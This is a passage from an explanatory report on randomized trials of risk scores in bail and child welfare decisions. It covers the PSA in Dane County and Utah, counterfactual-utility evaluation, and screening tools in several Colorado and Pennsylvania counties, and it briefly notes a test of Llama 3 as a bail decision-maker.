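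Researchers can count the first kind of error from court records, but the selective labels problem keeps them from counting the second, needless cash bail. Random assignment still lets them measure the change in needless cash bail without knowing how much there was to begin with.

The reasoning takes three steps:

1. Chance decided who was in each group, so the share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond should be the same in both.
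2. Each of these people got either a signature bond, which was the right decision, or needless cash bail.
3. If the share who correctly got a signature bond is higher in one group, the share who got needless cash bail must be lower by the same amount.

The counts published by Imai and colleagues show how this works. The figures below are per 1,000 defendants.

| What happened | No printout | With printout | Change |
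|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 224 | 213 | −11 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 524 | 531 | +7 |
| Cash bail | 252 | 256 | +4 |

For every 1,000 defendants, signature bonds followed by a new crime fell by 11. Correct signature bonds rose by 7, so needless cash bail must have fallen by 7. In total, there were a little under 18 fewer errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

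Ben-Michael and colleagues used a version of this calculation that adjusts for defendants' recorded characteristics. They also had slightly updated records, in which 25 percent of defendants committed a new crime, compared with 28 percent in the earlier data. They found no significant change in either kind of error or in the total, and concluded that the PSA did not improve the judge's decisions.

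They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the trial could easily have missed a real improvement. In the simple calculation above, the margin of error is about 73 errors per 1,000 cases either way. The printout raised the judge's agreement with the recommendation by only 56 cases per 1,000. Even if it never moved the judge away from the recommendation and all 56 changes corrected errors, the improvement would fall within that margin. Adjusting for defendants' characteristics should narrow the margin somewhat, and using the full set of cases would narrow it more.

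The method also assumes that the printout could affect a defendant's behavior only by changing the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail. But the judge could also order monitoring, drug tests or no contact with a particular person, and the analysis ignores these conditions. If the printout led the judge to add monitoring to some signature bonds, the monitoring could reduce crime, and the drop would look like the result of better choices between signature bonds and cash bail.

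### The recommendation alone

The trial had no group in which the recommendation automatically became the decision. To estimate how such a rule would have done, the researchers looked at the cases in which the judge and the recommendation disagreed. In the group without the printout, there were two kinds:

- In 195 cases, the judge granted a signature bond and the rule would have required cash bail. Court records show what these people did.
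- In 89 cases, the judge required cash bail and the rule would have granted a signature bond. Nobody knows what these people would have done.

Suppose 65 of the 195 committed a new crime. The rule would have avoided those 65 errors but added 130 needless cash bails. The overall result then depends on the 89. If none of them would have committed a new crime, the rule would have spared them all needless cash bail and made 24 fewer errors than the judge overall. If all of them would have committed one, the rule would have made 154 more errors than the judge.

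The true value lies between these limits, but the data don't show where. Random assignment helps narrow the range because what we learn from one group also applies to the other. Among people recommended for a signature bond, the judge gave cash bail to fewer when the printout was available, so that group has fewer missing outcomes.

Some comparisons are clear despite the missing outcomes. In the invented example, the rule would add at least 41 needless cash bails, even if all 89 of the unknown people would have stayed out of trouble. In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found that the PSA alone would have produced substantially more needless cash bail than the judge. They found no clear difference in the number of signature bonds followed by a new crime. Total errors were clearly higher under the rule for non-white defendants, but not for all defendants together.

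Much of this result reflects the framework being stricter than the judge. It recommended cash bail for 36 percent of defendants, while the judge required it for 25 percent. A stricter rule will usually produce more needless cash bail even if it ranks people well. Unlike the mid-Atlantic study, the Dane County comparison does not hold strictness equal, so it is a fair test of the county's framework but weaker evidence of how well the scores rank people. A more lenient cutoff might have done better.

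The researchers also asked when judges should see the recommendation and when they should simply follow it. In both analyses, the answer was only for people with fairly high scores on both scales and a flag for violence. Showing the recommendation only in those cases would have cut the error rate by about 1 percentage point, compared with never showing it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, a language model Meta released in April 2024, as the sole decision-maker. They told the model it was a judge in Dane County, gave it 12 facts about the defendant, and asked for a 0 or a 1 followed by an explanation. Llama 3 required needless cash bail much more often than the judge did. The model had no police account of the arrest and no figures for how often local defendants fail. The test covered one early model and one prompt, so it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

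### What each error costs

Counting errors gives a needless cash bail the same weight as a new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked how the comparison between the judge and the rule changes when one error is given more weight than the other. In the earlier notation, their ratio of the two weights is c_I divided by c_II, with cash bail in place of detention. The table gives the ratio at which the evidence starts to favor the judge without the printout, and the last column converts that ratio into a threshold for cash bail. The first row comes from the 2025 paper and the other two from the 2024 draft.

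| Outcome to prevent | Judge preferred if needless cash bail is at least this many times as bad | Equivalent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| New crime | 1.78 | 64% |
| Missed court date | 1.63 | 62% |
| New violent crime | 0.35 | 26% |

Below these ratios, the data do not show which is better. They never show the rule to be better, even when needless cash bail counts for only a hundredth as much as the failure.

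Someone who considers a failed release three times as bad as a needless restriction, as in the earlier examples, has a ratio of 0.33. That is below all three figures, so the trial does not settle the comparison for this person. The judge looks best to people who put a high value on liberty. The figure for violent crime is low, but many people would consider a violent crime ten or more times as bad as a needless cash bail, so the comparison remains open for them too.

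Imai and colleagues had reached a similar view by a different method. They estimated that a signature bond was the best choice for the vast majority of defendants, unless one considers a failure much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision. They also found that the recommendation helped only slightly to identify who needed cash bail.

Their method takes account of whether cash bail would have prevented the failure. For missed court dates, they estimated that 67 percent of defendants would appear in any case and 20 percent would miss court even with a large cash bail, so cash bail could make a difference only for the remaining 13 percent. The simpler count of errors treats cash bail for someone in the 20 percent as a correct decision, although it would not get them to court. The method relies on the strong assumption that the data include everything that influenced both the judge's decision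 and the defendant's behavior. In fact, the judge often knew about jobs and families, which the data leave out. Imai and colleagues checked how much such gaps might matter and got broadly similar results, with much more uncertainty for women. A sister trial in Utah allows a closer look at this way of evaluating decisions.

### When the judge learns from the score

The trial compares cases with and without the printout as if the cases were independent, but one judge decided them all. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this can give misleading results, and they use Dane County as their main example.

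The judge may learn something from the printouts and apply it in the odd-numbered cases, which come without one. Suppose the judge notices that people who missed court years ago still get high scores, and begins to treat all such people as riskier. Decisions in the two groups then become more alike, and the trial understates the effect of introducing the score, whether that effect is good or bad.

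The trial could also understate the effect if people pay more attention to advice they see regularly. In the simplest of Raji and Liu's models, a judge ignores the recommendation until it has appeared in more than a certain share of past cases, and then always follows it. If that share is 60 percent, a trial that shows the score in half of cases would measure no effect, even though the judge would follow every recommendation if the court fully adopted the tool. The Dane County judge responded to the printout, so this version of the model does not fit, but a milder one could.

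Other reactions would make the trial overstate the effect. A judge who sees many high-risk warnings may start to ignore them, and full adoption would produce roughly twice as many warnings as the trial did. A judge who sees the tool make mistakes may also stop trusting it, and would see more mistakes if every case came with a score.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate four effects that a simple comparison mixes together:

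- The **immediate effect** is the change when a person sees advice for the first time.
- The **habituation effect** is the further change after the person has seen it in every case for a while.
- The **global effect** is the sum of these two, and is what a court deciding whether to adopt a tool usually wants to know.
- The **skilling effect** is the change in the person's unaided decisions after a period of using the advice.

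Suppose a judge who has never seen a score makes 30 errors in 100 cases, and a judge who is used to having one makes 24. The global effect is 6 fewer errors. If the second judge has learned enough to make only 26 errors when the score is missing, a trial that provides the score in some of that judge's cases and not in others will show an improvement of just 2. If the judge has come to depend on the score and makes 33 errors without it, the trial will show an improvement of 9.

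The bias could therefore run in either direction. If judges carry what they learn from the score into cases where they don't see it, the measured effect would shrink toward zero, so the finding of no improvement in Dane County is the most vulnerable to this objection. The carryover would also affect the comparison with the recommendation alone, because the "judge alone" there was using the PSA in half of the other cases.

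Imai and colleagues tested whether the printouts in some cases affected decisions in others by checking whether the judge's decisions on one hearing date depended on the share of cases with a printout on the previous date. They found no sign of this (p = 0.71). By their calculation, the test would reliably detect only a large effect, one that multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. It would also miss a lasting effect, such as a judge learning something from the printouts in the first month and applying it every day afterwards, because those decisions would not depend on the previous date's printouts.

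Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by including only each person's first case in the trial. This prevents a defendant's earlier hearing from influencing a later one, but what a judge learns from other defendants' cases can still influence the judge's decisions.

A better design would randomize judges as well as cases. Raji and Liu point to trials in other fields that randomize at two levels. In a court, some judges might see the score in every case, some in half and some in none, which would show how the score's effect depends on how often a judge sees it. Philadelphia's 1981 experiment with bail guidelines was closer to this design than the Dane County trial was, because it randomized judges.

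Wang and Baiocchi propose a more elaborate version, the stepped double wedge. Some decision-makers always have the advice and some never do. Others start without it and receive it at different times, and a final group starts with it and loses it at different times. Comparing the groups separates the four effects. For example, to see whether using the score changed judges' own skills, researchers can compare judges who have just lost it with judges who never had it.

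This design needs many judges, and in the researchers' simulations it reduces bias but makes estimates less precise. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 accounted for how people's behavior changes with repeated use. Dane County could not have used either design with a single judge. Even a perfect comparison of that judge's cases would not show how other judges respond to the PSA.

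## Utah bail: how the verdict on a score depends on the objective

A companion trial in Utah tested the same tool on judges in four counties. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) use its data in *Triage Score* to argue that a risk score gives judges only half of the information they need. They also find that whether the score helped depends on how heavily an evaluator weighs the harms of crime and of cash bail.

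### Decisions made on paper

Utah's courts introduced the PSA in May 2018. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported that a legislative committee had encouraged them to halt the change and that the bail bond industry opposed it. The trial took place in Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber counties and randomly assigned whether each defendant's judge received the PSA printout. The analysis covers 9,855 first arrests.

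Judges made the first bail decision without a hearing, so neither the defendant nor any lawyer could speak. They read the charges and a sworn statement, usually a paragraph or two by the arresting officer, and could search online for a criminal record. The researchers later obtained the same files.

A judge could release the defendant without cash bail, set low or high cash bail, or order detention with no bail. The main analysis reduces these options to two, release and cash bail. "Release" here means only that the judge required no cash, and some of these people still stayed in jail for other reasons.

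| Judge's decision | No score | With score |
|---|---|---|
| Release, as recommended | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release, against the recommendation | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Cash bail, against a recommendation to release | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Cash bail, when the tool did not recommend release | 29.0% | 30.3% |
| **All releases** | **18.3%** | **23.6%** |

The rise of 5.3 percentage points is much too large to be due to chance, but judges remained far harsher than the recommendations, which were to release about 65 percent of defendants.

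Almost all of the change came from people the tool recommended releasing. Judges released 20 percent of them without the score and 28 percent with it. For everyone else, the release rate only rose from 15 to 16 percent. In Dane County, the printout made the judge harsher toward some people and more lenient toward others. Utah's judges had little room to become harsher, because they already required cash bail from about 85 percent of the people the tool did not recommend releasing.

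As in Dane County, the trial did not record judges' own estimates of risk, so it cannot show whether the printout changed their beliefs or their objectives.

### What cash bail would change

Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* describes the PSA as a way to gauge a defendant's risk if released. A judge choosing between release and cash bail also needs to know the risk under cash bail. Cash bail can prevent a new crime, for instance by keeping the defendant in jail, or contribute to one, perhaps because the defendant loses a job while trying to raise the money.

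Imai and colleagues therefore divide defendants into four groups:

- **Safe:** no new arrest under either decision.
- **Preventable:** a new arrest only if the judge releases them.
- **Backlash:** a new arrest only if the judge requires cash bail.
- **Hopeless:** a new arrest under either decision.

A risk score estimates the combined share of "preventable" and "hopeless" cases, but cash bail helps only with the preventable ones. Suppose two defendants each have a 30 percent chance of a new arrest if released. The table shows what would happen to 100 people like each defendant.

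| | Like the first defendant | Like the second defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 65 | 60 |
| Preventable | 25 | 5 |
| Backlash | 5 | 10 |
| Hopeless | 5 | 25 |
| **New arrests if released** | **30** | **30** |
| **New arrests under cash bail** | **10** | **35** |

Suppose a new arrest counts as a loss of 1 and cash bail as a loss of 0.1. Releasing either defendant then has an expected loss of 0.30. Requiring cash bail has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.10 = 0.20 for the first defendant and 0.1 + 0.35 = 0.45 for the second. The judge should require cash bail from the first and release the second, although their risk scores are identical.

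A triage score would estimate how likely a defendant is to belong to each group. The paper explains how to evaluate decisions this way but does not build such a score. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, had already defined risk as the chance of an outcome under a stated intervention. The newer framework is based on the outcomes under every available decision together.

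### Costs that depend on what would have happened

When a judge requires cash bail, neither a safe defendant nor a preventable one is arrested again, so the observed result is the same. An ordinary utility function must give the two cases the same value because it depends only on the decision and its result. A counterfactual utility also depends on what would have happened under the other decision, so it can assign a lower value to cash bail for the safe defendant.

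Imai and colleagues set the loss from a new arrest after release at 1 and vary three other numbers, labeled here b, a and r. The loss from cash bail itself is b, and the loss from a new arrest after cash bail is a. The regret of requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again if released is r. Releasing someone who would not have been arrested again under cash bail carries a smaller regret, r × a.

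| Group | Cost of release | Cost of cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | r × a | b + r |
| Preventable | 1 + r × a | b |
| Backlash | 0 | b + a + r |
| Hopeless | 1 | b + a |

Releasing a safe defendant carries a regret of r × a, even though nothing went wrong and cash bail would have achieved nothing more. This follows from a restriction called additivity. The loss from a decision must be a sum of separate parts, one for the outcome under release and one for the outcome under cash bail, so regret cannot depend on how the two outcomes compare. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, and Koch and Imai (2025) proved that data can therefore identify the average loss only if the loss has this form.

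Let p0 be a defendant's risk if released and p1 the risk under cash bail. Adding up the costs in the table shows that cash bail is the better choice when:

p0 − a × p1 > (b + r × (1 − a)) / (1 + r)

If a is 0, new arrests after cash bail do not count, and the left side is the risk that an ordinary score predicts. With b at 0.1 and r at 0.2, the threshold is 0.25, the same as in the earlier bail example. If a is 1, the left side is how much cash bail reduces the risk.

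The formula also shows that changing b, the utility loss from cash bail, can reproduce the effect of regret. With a at 0 and b at 0.1, raising r from 0 to 0.5 moves the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4. Setting b to 0.4 with no regret has the same effect. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary utilities can always reproduce additive counterfactual utilities when there are only two decisions. Counterfactual utilities become more expressive with three or more decisions, but the Utah results use two.

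### Judges with and without the score

When there are only two possible decisions, random assignment is enough to compare judges who have the score with judges who do not, by the same reasoning as in Dane County. The paper's published percentages allow a rough comparison. New arrests here cover two years and include citations for offenses that can lead to incarceration. The figures are per 1,000 defendants.

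| What happened | No score | With score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, no new arrest | 161 | 206 | +45 |
| Release, then a new arrest | 22 | 30 | +8 |
| Cash bail, no new arrest | 676 | 623 | −53 |
| Cash bail, then a new arrest | 141 | 141 | 0 |

With the score, judges required cash bail from 53 fewer people, and there were 8 more new arrests. The margin of error for the change in arrests is about 15 either way, so the increase could easily be due to chance. Taking these figures at face value and leaving regret aside, the score was worth having if requiring cash bail from one person is more than roughly a sixth as bad as one new arrest (b above about 0.16).

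The next table gives this break-even value of b for the levels of regret that Imai and colleagues try. The score does better when the penalty on cash bail is higher than the value shown.

| | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrests after cash bail don't count (a = 0) | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| They count in full (a = 1) | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

If an evaluator sets b at 0.2 and r at 0.5, the score improved judges' decisions when a is 0 and made them worse when a is 1, even though the decisions and arrests are the same in both cases. In the first row, regret favors release because it applies mainly to needless cash bail. In the second row, it applies equally to both decisions and, on balance, gives more weight to preventing arrests.

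Imai and colleagues made their own estimates with statistical models that adjust for defendants' characteristics. For missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests, they tested whether judges did clearly better with the score, clearly better without it, or neither, under each combination of weights in the objective. The more weight the objective gave to avoiding cash bail, the more often judges did clearly better with the score. A small weight on regret also favored using the score, but this effect weakened as the weight increased.

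The results became less clear when the objective counted new arrests after cash bail. The paper explains that the ranking then depends on the mix of the four groups as well as on overall harshness. Statistical noise probably contributes too, since most new arrests followed cash bail. I ran a rough test of the counts above, with no regret. If arrests after cash bail don't count, the evidence clearly favors judges without the score when b is below about 0.06 and judges with it when b is above about 0.26. If they count in full, the evidence never clearly favors judges without the score, and it favors judges with it only when b is above about 0.4.

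The paper reports that the range of costs favoring the score generally grows as the regret parameter a rises, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. For new arrests, the break-even table implies the opposite when a is 0.5 or 1. Most people would have no new arrest under cash bail, so raising a mainly adds regret to releases.

### The score alone, and what the files leave out

The recommendation is harder to evaluate on its own. Out of every 1,000 people, it would have released 527 whom judges required to post cash bail without seeing the score, and nobody knows how many of those 527 would have been arrested again after release. It would also have required cash bail from 50 people whom those judges released.

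Suppose there is no regret and new arrests after cash bail don't count. If 9.8 percent of the 527 would have had a new arrest, the same rate as among people released in line with the recommendation, the rule would beat the judges whenever b is above 0.09. If the true rate were 25 percent, b would have to be above 0.26. Whether the rule beats the judges therefore depends on this unknown rate as well as on the objective.

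Imai and colleagues fill in the missing outcomes by assuming, as in Dane County, that the data include everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behavior. The assumption is more believable in Utah than in most courts because there was no hearing at which a judge could notice something the files omit.

The method uses one model to predict the judge's decision from the file and another to predict new arrests from the file and the decision. It then corrects the predictions using the observed outcomes. To include the officers' statements, the researchers had a language model reproduce each text and extracted the model's internal numerical representation of it. A neural network condensed that representation into a smaller set of features that help predict decisions and arrests.

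The assumption could still fail in several ways:

- A judge may have remembered the defendant, or found details in an online search that the recorded criminal history does not capture.
- The neural network may have lost something in the officer's statement that influenced the judge and also predicted a new arrest.
- Counties may differ in both judges' strictness and how readily police make arrests. The paper's list of characteristics does not include the county, although the officer's statement may reveal it.

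The method also needs every kind of defendant to include some who were released and some who were given cash bail. Judges who didn't have the score released only 18 percent of defendants, so the most serious cases may include few or no releases to learn from.

These problems matter less for comparing judges' decisions with and without the score, but that comparison assumes that seeing printouts in some cases did not change how judges handled cases without them.

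### Rules learned from the data

Imai and colleagues used the same estimates to search for a better rule, in the form of the best decision tree at each combination of costs. They allowed at most two yes-or-no questions per defendant, so a tree could sort people into at most four groups.

The best tree depends on the costs, so the search starts again whenever they change. Depending on the objective, the best tree recommends more or less cash bail than judges currently require. For missed court dates, with regret at 0.1, the recommended amount of cash bail fell substantially as the cost of a missed date after cash bail rose. This makes sense if many people given cash bail would miss court anyway.

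Imai and colleagues reported preliminary results in January 2026 from a simpler search that changed only the cutoff for the PSA's violence flag. The best cutoff raised the share of people facing cash bail by as much as 31 percent or lowered it by as much as 6 percent, depending on how harms were weighted.

As regret and the cost of cash bail rose, the estimated results for judges worsened much more than those for the learned trees. This comparison favors the trees, because the researchers chose a new tree for each objective while the judges' decisions stayed the same. A judge who shared the evaluator's objective might also have decided differently.

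### Whether such utilities make sense

Some statisticians think decisions should not depend on what would have happened under a different choice. In *Russian roulette* (2024), Gelman and Mikhaeil consider a forced choice between two guns, one with a 1 in 6 chance of killing the player and the other with a 1 in 7 chance. If a life saved by choosing the safer gun counts only half as much as a life saved by choosing the other, maximizing a counterfactual utility can mean choosing the more dangerous gun.

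In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply that choosing the option with the higher risk can be reasonable in a bail case with the same numbers. Suppose 1 in 6 defendants would have a new arrest if released and 1 in 7 under cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, cash bail prevents a new arrest for 14 percent of defendants and causes one for 12 percent. Someone who thinks it is twice as bad for the state to cause a harm as to fail to prevent one would choose release, even though it leads to slightly more arrests.

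But that conclusion depends on assuming independence, which cannot be tested with data. If cash bail never caused a new arrest, it would still prevent one for 2.4 percent of defendants, and the same person would choose cash bail. The Utah method could not estimate this utility because it is not additive, so the method excludes the principle of doing no harm, one of the most intuitive reasons for using counterfactual utilities.

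In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), Sarvet and Stensrud object that there is no direct evidence that groups like "preventable" and "backlash" exist, and that patients would almost never learn which group they were in. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) adds that ranking treatments by such harms can produce a cycle in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. Koch and colleagues prove that preferences can remain consistent if they cover everything that could have happened, but accept that rankings based only on actual outcomes may be inconsistent.

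This dispute largely doesn't affect the Utah comparisons, because an ordinary utility would rank the same two decisions in the same way. The practical difficulty is choosing the costs. Imai and colleagues leave that choice to decision-makers and say that a real application would require careful work to determine them.

The first applications may be outside bail. According to Harvard Impact Labs' *Triage Scores*, researchers plan to build and test these scores with a legal aid group in Philadelphia and a prosecutor's office in Norfolk, Virginia. The legal aid group would use them to find child custody clients who are likely to succeed only with one-on-one help, and the prosecutors would use them to decide when to offer a plea bargain.

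## Child welfare screening: what caseworkers do with a score

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a child protection agency must decide whether to investigate. It either "screens in" the report and sends an investigator to visit the family, or "screens out" the report, in which case the family usually hears nothing about it. According to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), US agencies receive about four million calls a year and cannot visit every family.

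Screening out the wrong report can leave a child in danger, while a needless investigation puts a family through an intrusive and sometimes traumatic visit. These harms are c_II and c_I, respectively, in the earlier notation, and investigation is the cautious choice. The law settles some cases. Colorado, for example, requires an investigation when a report clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the family has no history with the agency.

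### Douglas County: a score that rarely changed a decision

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to review new reports. The county's tool scores each child from 1 to 20 on the chance of removal from home within two years. It draws on 460 items from records of past child protection contact and public benefits, and uses nothing from the new report. At the time of the study, children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal, and children with a score of 20 had a 35 percent chance.

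The county randomly chose which teams could see the score. Those teams were supposed to discuss the report, look at the score, and then make a final decision. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. The transcripts record what caseworkers said while deciding, not how they explained their decisions afterwards.

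When the score agreed with the team's view, caseworkers noted this with some satisfaction and continued. They paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in the middle of little use. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another called middling scores "useless". The screen also showed the chance of removal from home at each score, which could have helped a team set a threshold, but caseworkers discussed only the score.

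When caseworkers disagreed with the score, they usually looked for a fault in the tool. Like judges who set scores aside, they thought it missed important circumstances. They complained that it relied on old records and could not account for a recent event, such as a divorce or a parent stopping medication. One team screened out a report despite a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns. Caseworkers also suspected that the tool gave too much weight to alcohol abuse, and they had information it lacked, such as whether the caller was a parent in a custody dispute.

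Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision:

- A team had planned to screen out a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, one caseworker returned to the child's cuts, which might have come from scratching, and argued that nobody could rule out abuse.
- Another team had planned to screen out a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker felt uncomfortable and alerted the colleagues handling that case, so that they could combine the two.

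In both cases, the team already had the evidence that changed its mind. The score gave someone a reason to look at it again.

Teams had the score for only some of the 207 reports, so the two changes should be compared with that smaller number. Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant relationship between scores and decisions, but the margin of error is wide enough that the odds of an investigation could be three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The recordings come from the tool's early days, when some caseworkers admitted they had not read the training materials.

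There was at least one sign of the objective channel. A team worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision to screen out a report "because of the score", a concern unrelated to whether the child was in danger.

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published the results of the full trial in 2025. As Eiermann and colleagues summarize them, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, with no matching change for low-risk ones. They suggest that a high score may have made caseworkers more afraid of missing a child in danger. The score could also produce this pattern by changing caseworkers' beliefs about risk, because a score of 20 is much more informative than a low one. Most children have a small chance of removal, so learning that a child's chance is below 5 percent changes those beliefs little.

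Grimon and Mills report that the trial found slightly shorter discussions but was too small to detect effects on children. The pandemic also disrupted the trial, and a family that was reported again could move from the group without the score to the group with it.

### Fewer injuries without following the score

Grimon and Mills ran a trial of a similar tool in another, larger Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. They randomly assigned households to groups, and a household that was reported again stayed in its original group. The trial covered 4,681 children and about 170 caseworkers, who worked in teams of about five. The caseworkers wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

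The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which neither the tool nor the caseworkers used. They chose six types of hospital visit associated with maltreatment and combined them into a harm index. The table shows the main results from the February 2026 version of their paper. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

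| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per child | 0.17 | −21% | 0.07 |
| High-priority admissions per child | 0.54 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Visits related to substance abuse, per child | 0.08 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Children in the worst 1 percent of the harm index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |

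All six types of visit became less common, although none of the changes is significant at the usual 5 percent level. The often-quoted 21 percent fall in injuries has a margin of error from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. The result for the worst 1 percent is stronger, but Grimon and Mills had not planned that comparison in advance. They had chosen the six types of visit beforehand, but not the method of combining them.

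The number of investigations did not change, and caseworkers did not become more likely to investigate children with high scores. With or without the tool, they investigated high scorers and low scorers at about the same rate. An evaluation that measured only whether decisions had moved closer to the score would have found that the tool had no effect.

Having the score changed which children the teams chose to investigate at a given score level. Random assignment made the two groups of children equally at risk to begin with. Among children the teams screened out, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group with the score, so those teams apparently left out safer children. Investigators also found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited when the teams had the score, compared with 6 percent when the teams did not. The investigators did not have the score, so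 it probably did not make them look harder.

The biggest improvement seems to have been among children with a score of 20, the highest. Those whom teams screened out later had a harm index about 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool, and about 0.1 above with it. Teams using the tool still screened out many of these children, but they seem to have been better at picking the ones who could safely be left alone.

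The estimated benefit may still be too large. Teams screened out about 70 percent of children, so a fall of 0.06 in that group's average harm would lower the average for all children by about 0.04, but only if investigations protected the at-risk children whom better choices moved out of the group. For average harm to fall by 0.05, investigations would have had to prevent all of the harm to those children and slightly more. That seems unlikely, but a smaller benefit would fit the data, since the margin of error for the overall effect runs from almost zero to about 0.10.

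### Directing attention

Grimon and Mills think the score helped by changing what caseworkers talked about. Most of its predictive power comes from the family's past contact with the agency. Caseworkers could already look up nearly all of this history, but piecing it together might take a team much of the meeting. With the score as a summary, they could spend more effort on the new report and on what had changed since the last one.

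Suppose two children both have a score of 18. An investigator visited the first child's family two months ago, and the new report repeats the same complaint. The second child's mother had been sober for three years and has just started drinking again. The scores are equally high, but a caseworker has more reason to visit the second family because the mother's relapse is new.

The teams' written notes offer some support for this account. When teams had the score, their notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody and 4.3 points more likely to include words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The reduction in harm was also concentrated in complicated cases, including those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

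The changes in wording are small, and the researchers chose the word lists themselves. Some words on the time list, such as "history", might appear only because a caseworker was explaining the score. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have led teams to think about the family's past.

If this explanation is right, the score worked mainly through the belief channel, but indirectly. Teams would have used it as a prompt to examine other evidence, rather than moving their own estimates of risk toward it. This remains an inference, because the trial did not record those estimates. It is harder to argue that the score made caseworkers more cautious in general, because they investigated no more families, although they might not have had the staff to investigate more.

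The timing of the score may partly explain why caseworkers in Douglas County used it less. Teams there saw it after they had discussed the case and formed a view, so they could use it only to check that view. In the later trial, teams saw it after hearing the report but before their main discussion. Nobody has tested the effect of timing directly, and the Douglas County trial was too small to rule out a benefit similar to the later trial's.

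Grimon and Mills compared teams that had the score with a simulated rule that investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the rule's favor, that no child it newly screened out would come to more harm. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, the teams still did slightly better than the rule, though the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore does not prove that people and the tool together do better than the tool alone, but it does suggest that forcing teams to follow the score would have gained little.

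A score can also help when people do follow it. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomly gave supervisors in Northampton County a score in a trial covering 4,752 child referrals. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, perhaps partly because children in foster care no longer live in the homes where the reported harm took place.

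### Allegheny County: when the score was wrong

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its screening tool in August 2016. The hotline worker handling a report sees a score from 1 to 20. The first version predicted both the chance that a child would be removed from home and the chance of another report, and showed the higher score. The county later dropped the second prediction. Its human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that a high score on that prediction could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

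The Allegheny tool also makes a recommendation. If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the tool marks the report for investigation, and a worker who wants to screen it out needs a supervisor's approval.

For a time, a fault made the tool calculate some scores from incorrect data. Database queries wrongly returned zeros, for example, so a family with a long history might appear to have none. Most of the resulting errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which extends their 2020 paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used the fault to test whether workers followed the score blindly.

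Researchers recalculated the correct scores and compared reports that should have had the same score. Workers were more likely to investigate reports whose displayed scores were too low, with odds about 1.7 times as high as for correctly scored reports. If they had relied entirely on the displayed score, they would have investigated fewer of these reports. Investigations of these reports were also more likely to lead to services for the family or a reopened case, which suggests that the workers were right to be concerned.

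Workers had good opportunities to notice a problem. They heard the details of the call and could still see the correct records in the county's data system. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, an advantage that may not last. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived.

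The test has an important weakness because the fault did not affect reports at random. Children whose scores were too low seem to have been at greater risk than other children with the same correct score. Suppose workers should have investigated 80 percent of the reports scored too low but investigated only 70 percent, compared with 60 percent of the correctly scored reports. The higher rate would make it look as if workers had corrected the error, even though the low scores had misled them in some cases. The study therefore shows that workers did not follow the score blindly, but it cannot rule out that the score sometimes misled them.

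Workers may have found the recommendation harder to resist. In 41 cases, the tool wrongly marked a report for investigation. Workers seem to have investigated these reports more often than they should have, and the investigations were less likely to lead to services. The evidence is weak because there were so few cases, but it fits the model in which a mistake has worse consequences when it goes against a recommendation. It would also fit if workers simply didn't want to ask a supervisor for permission.

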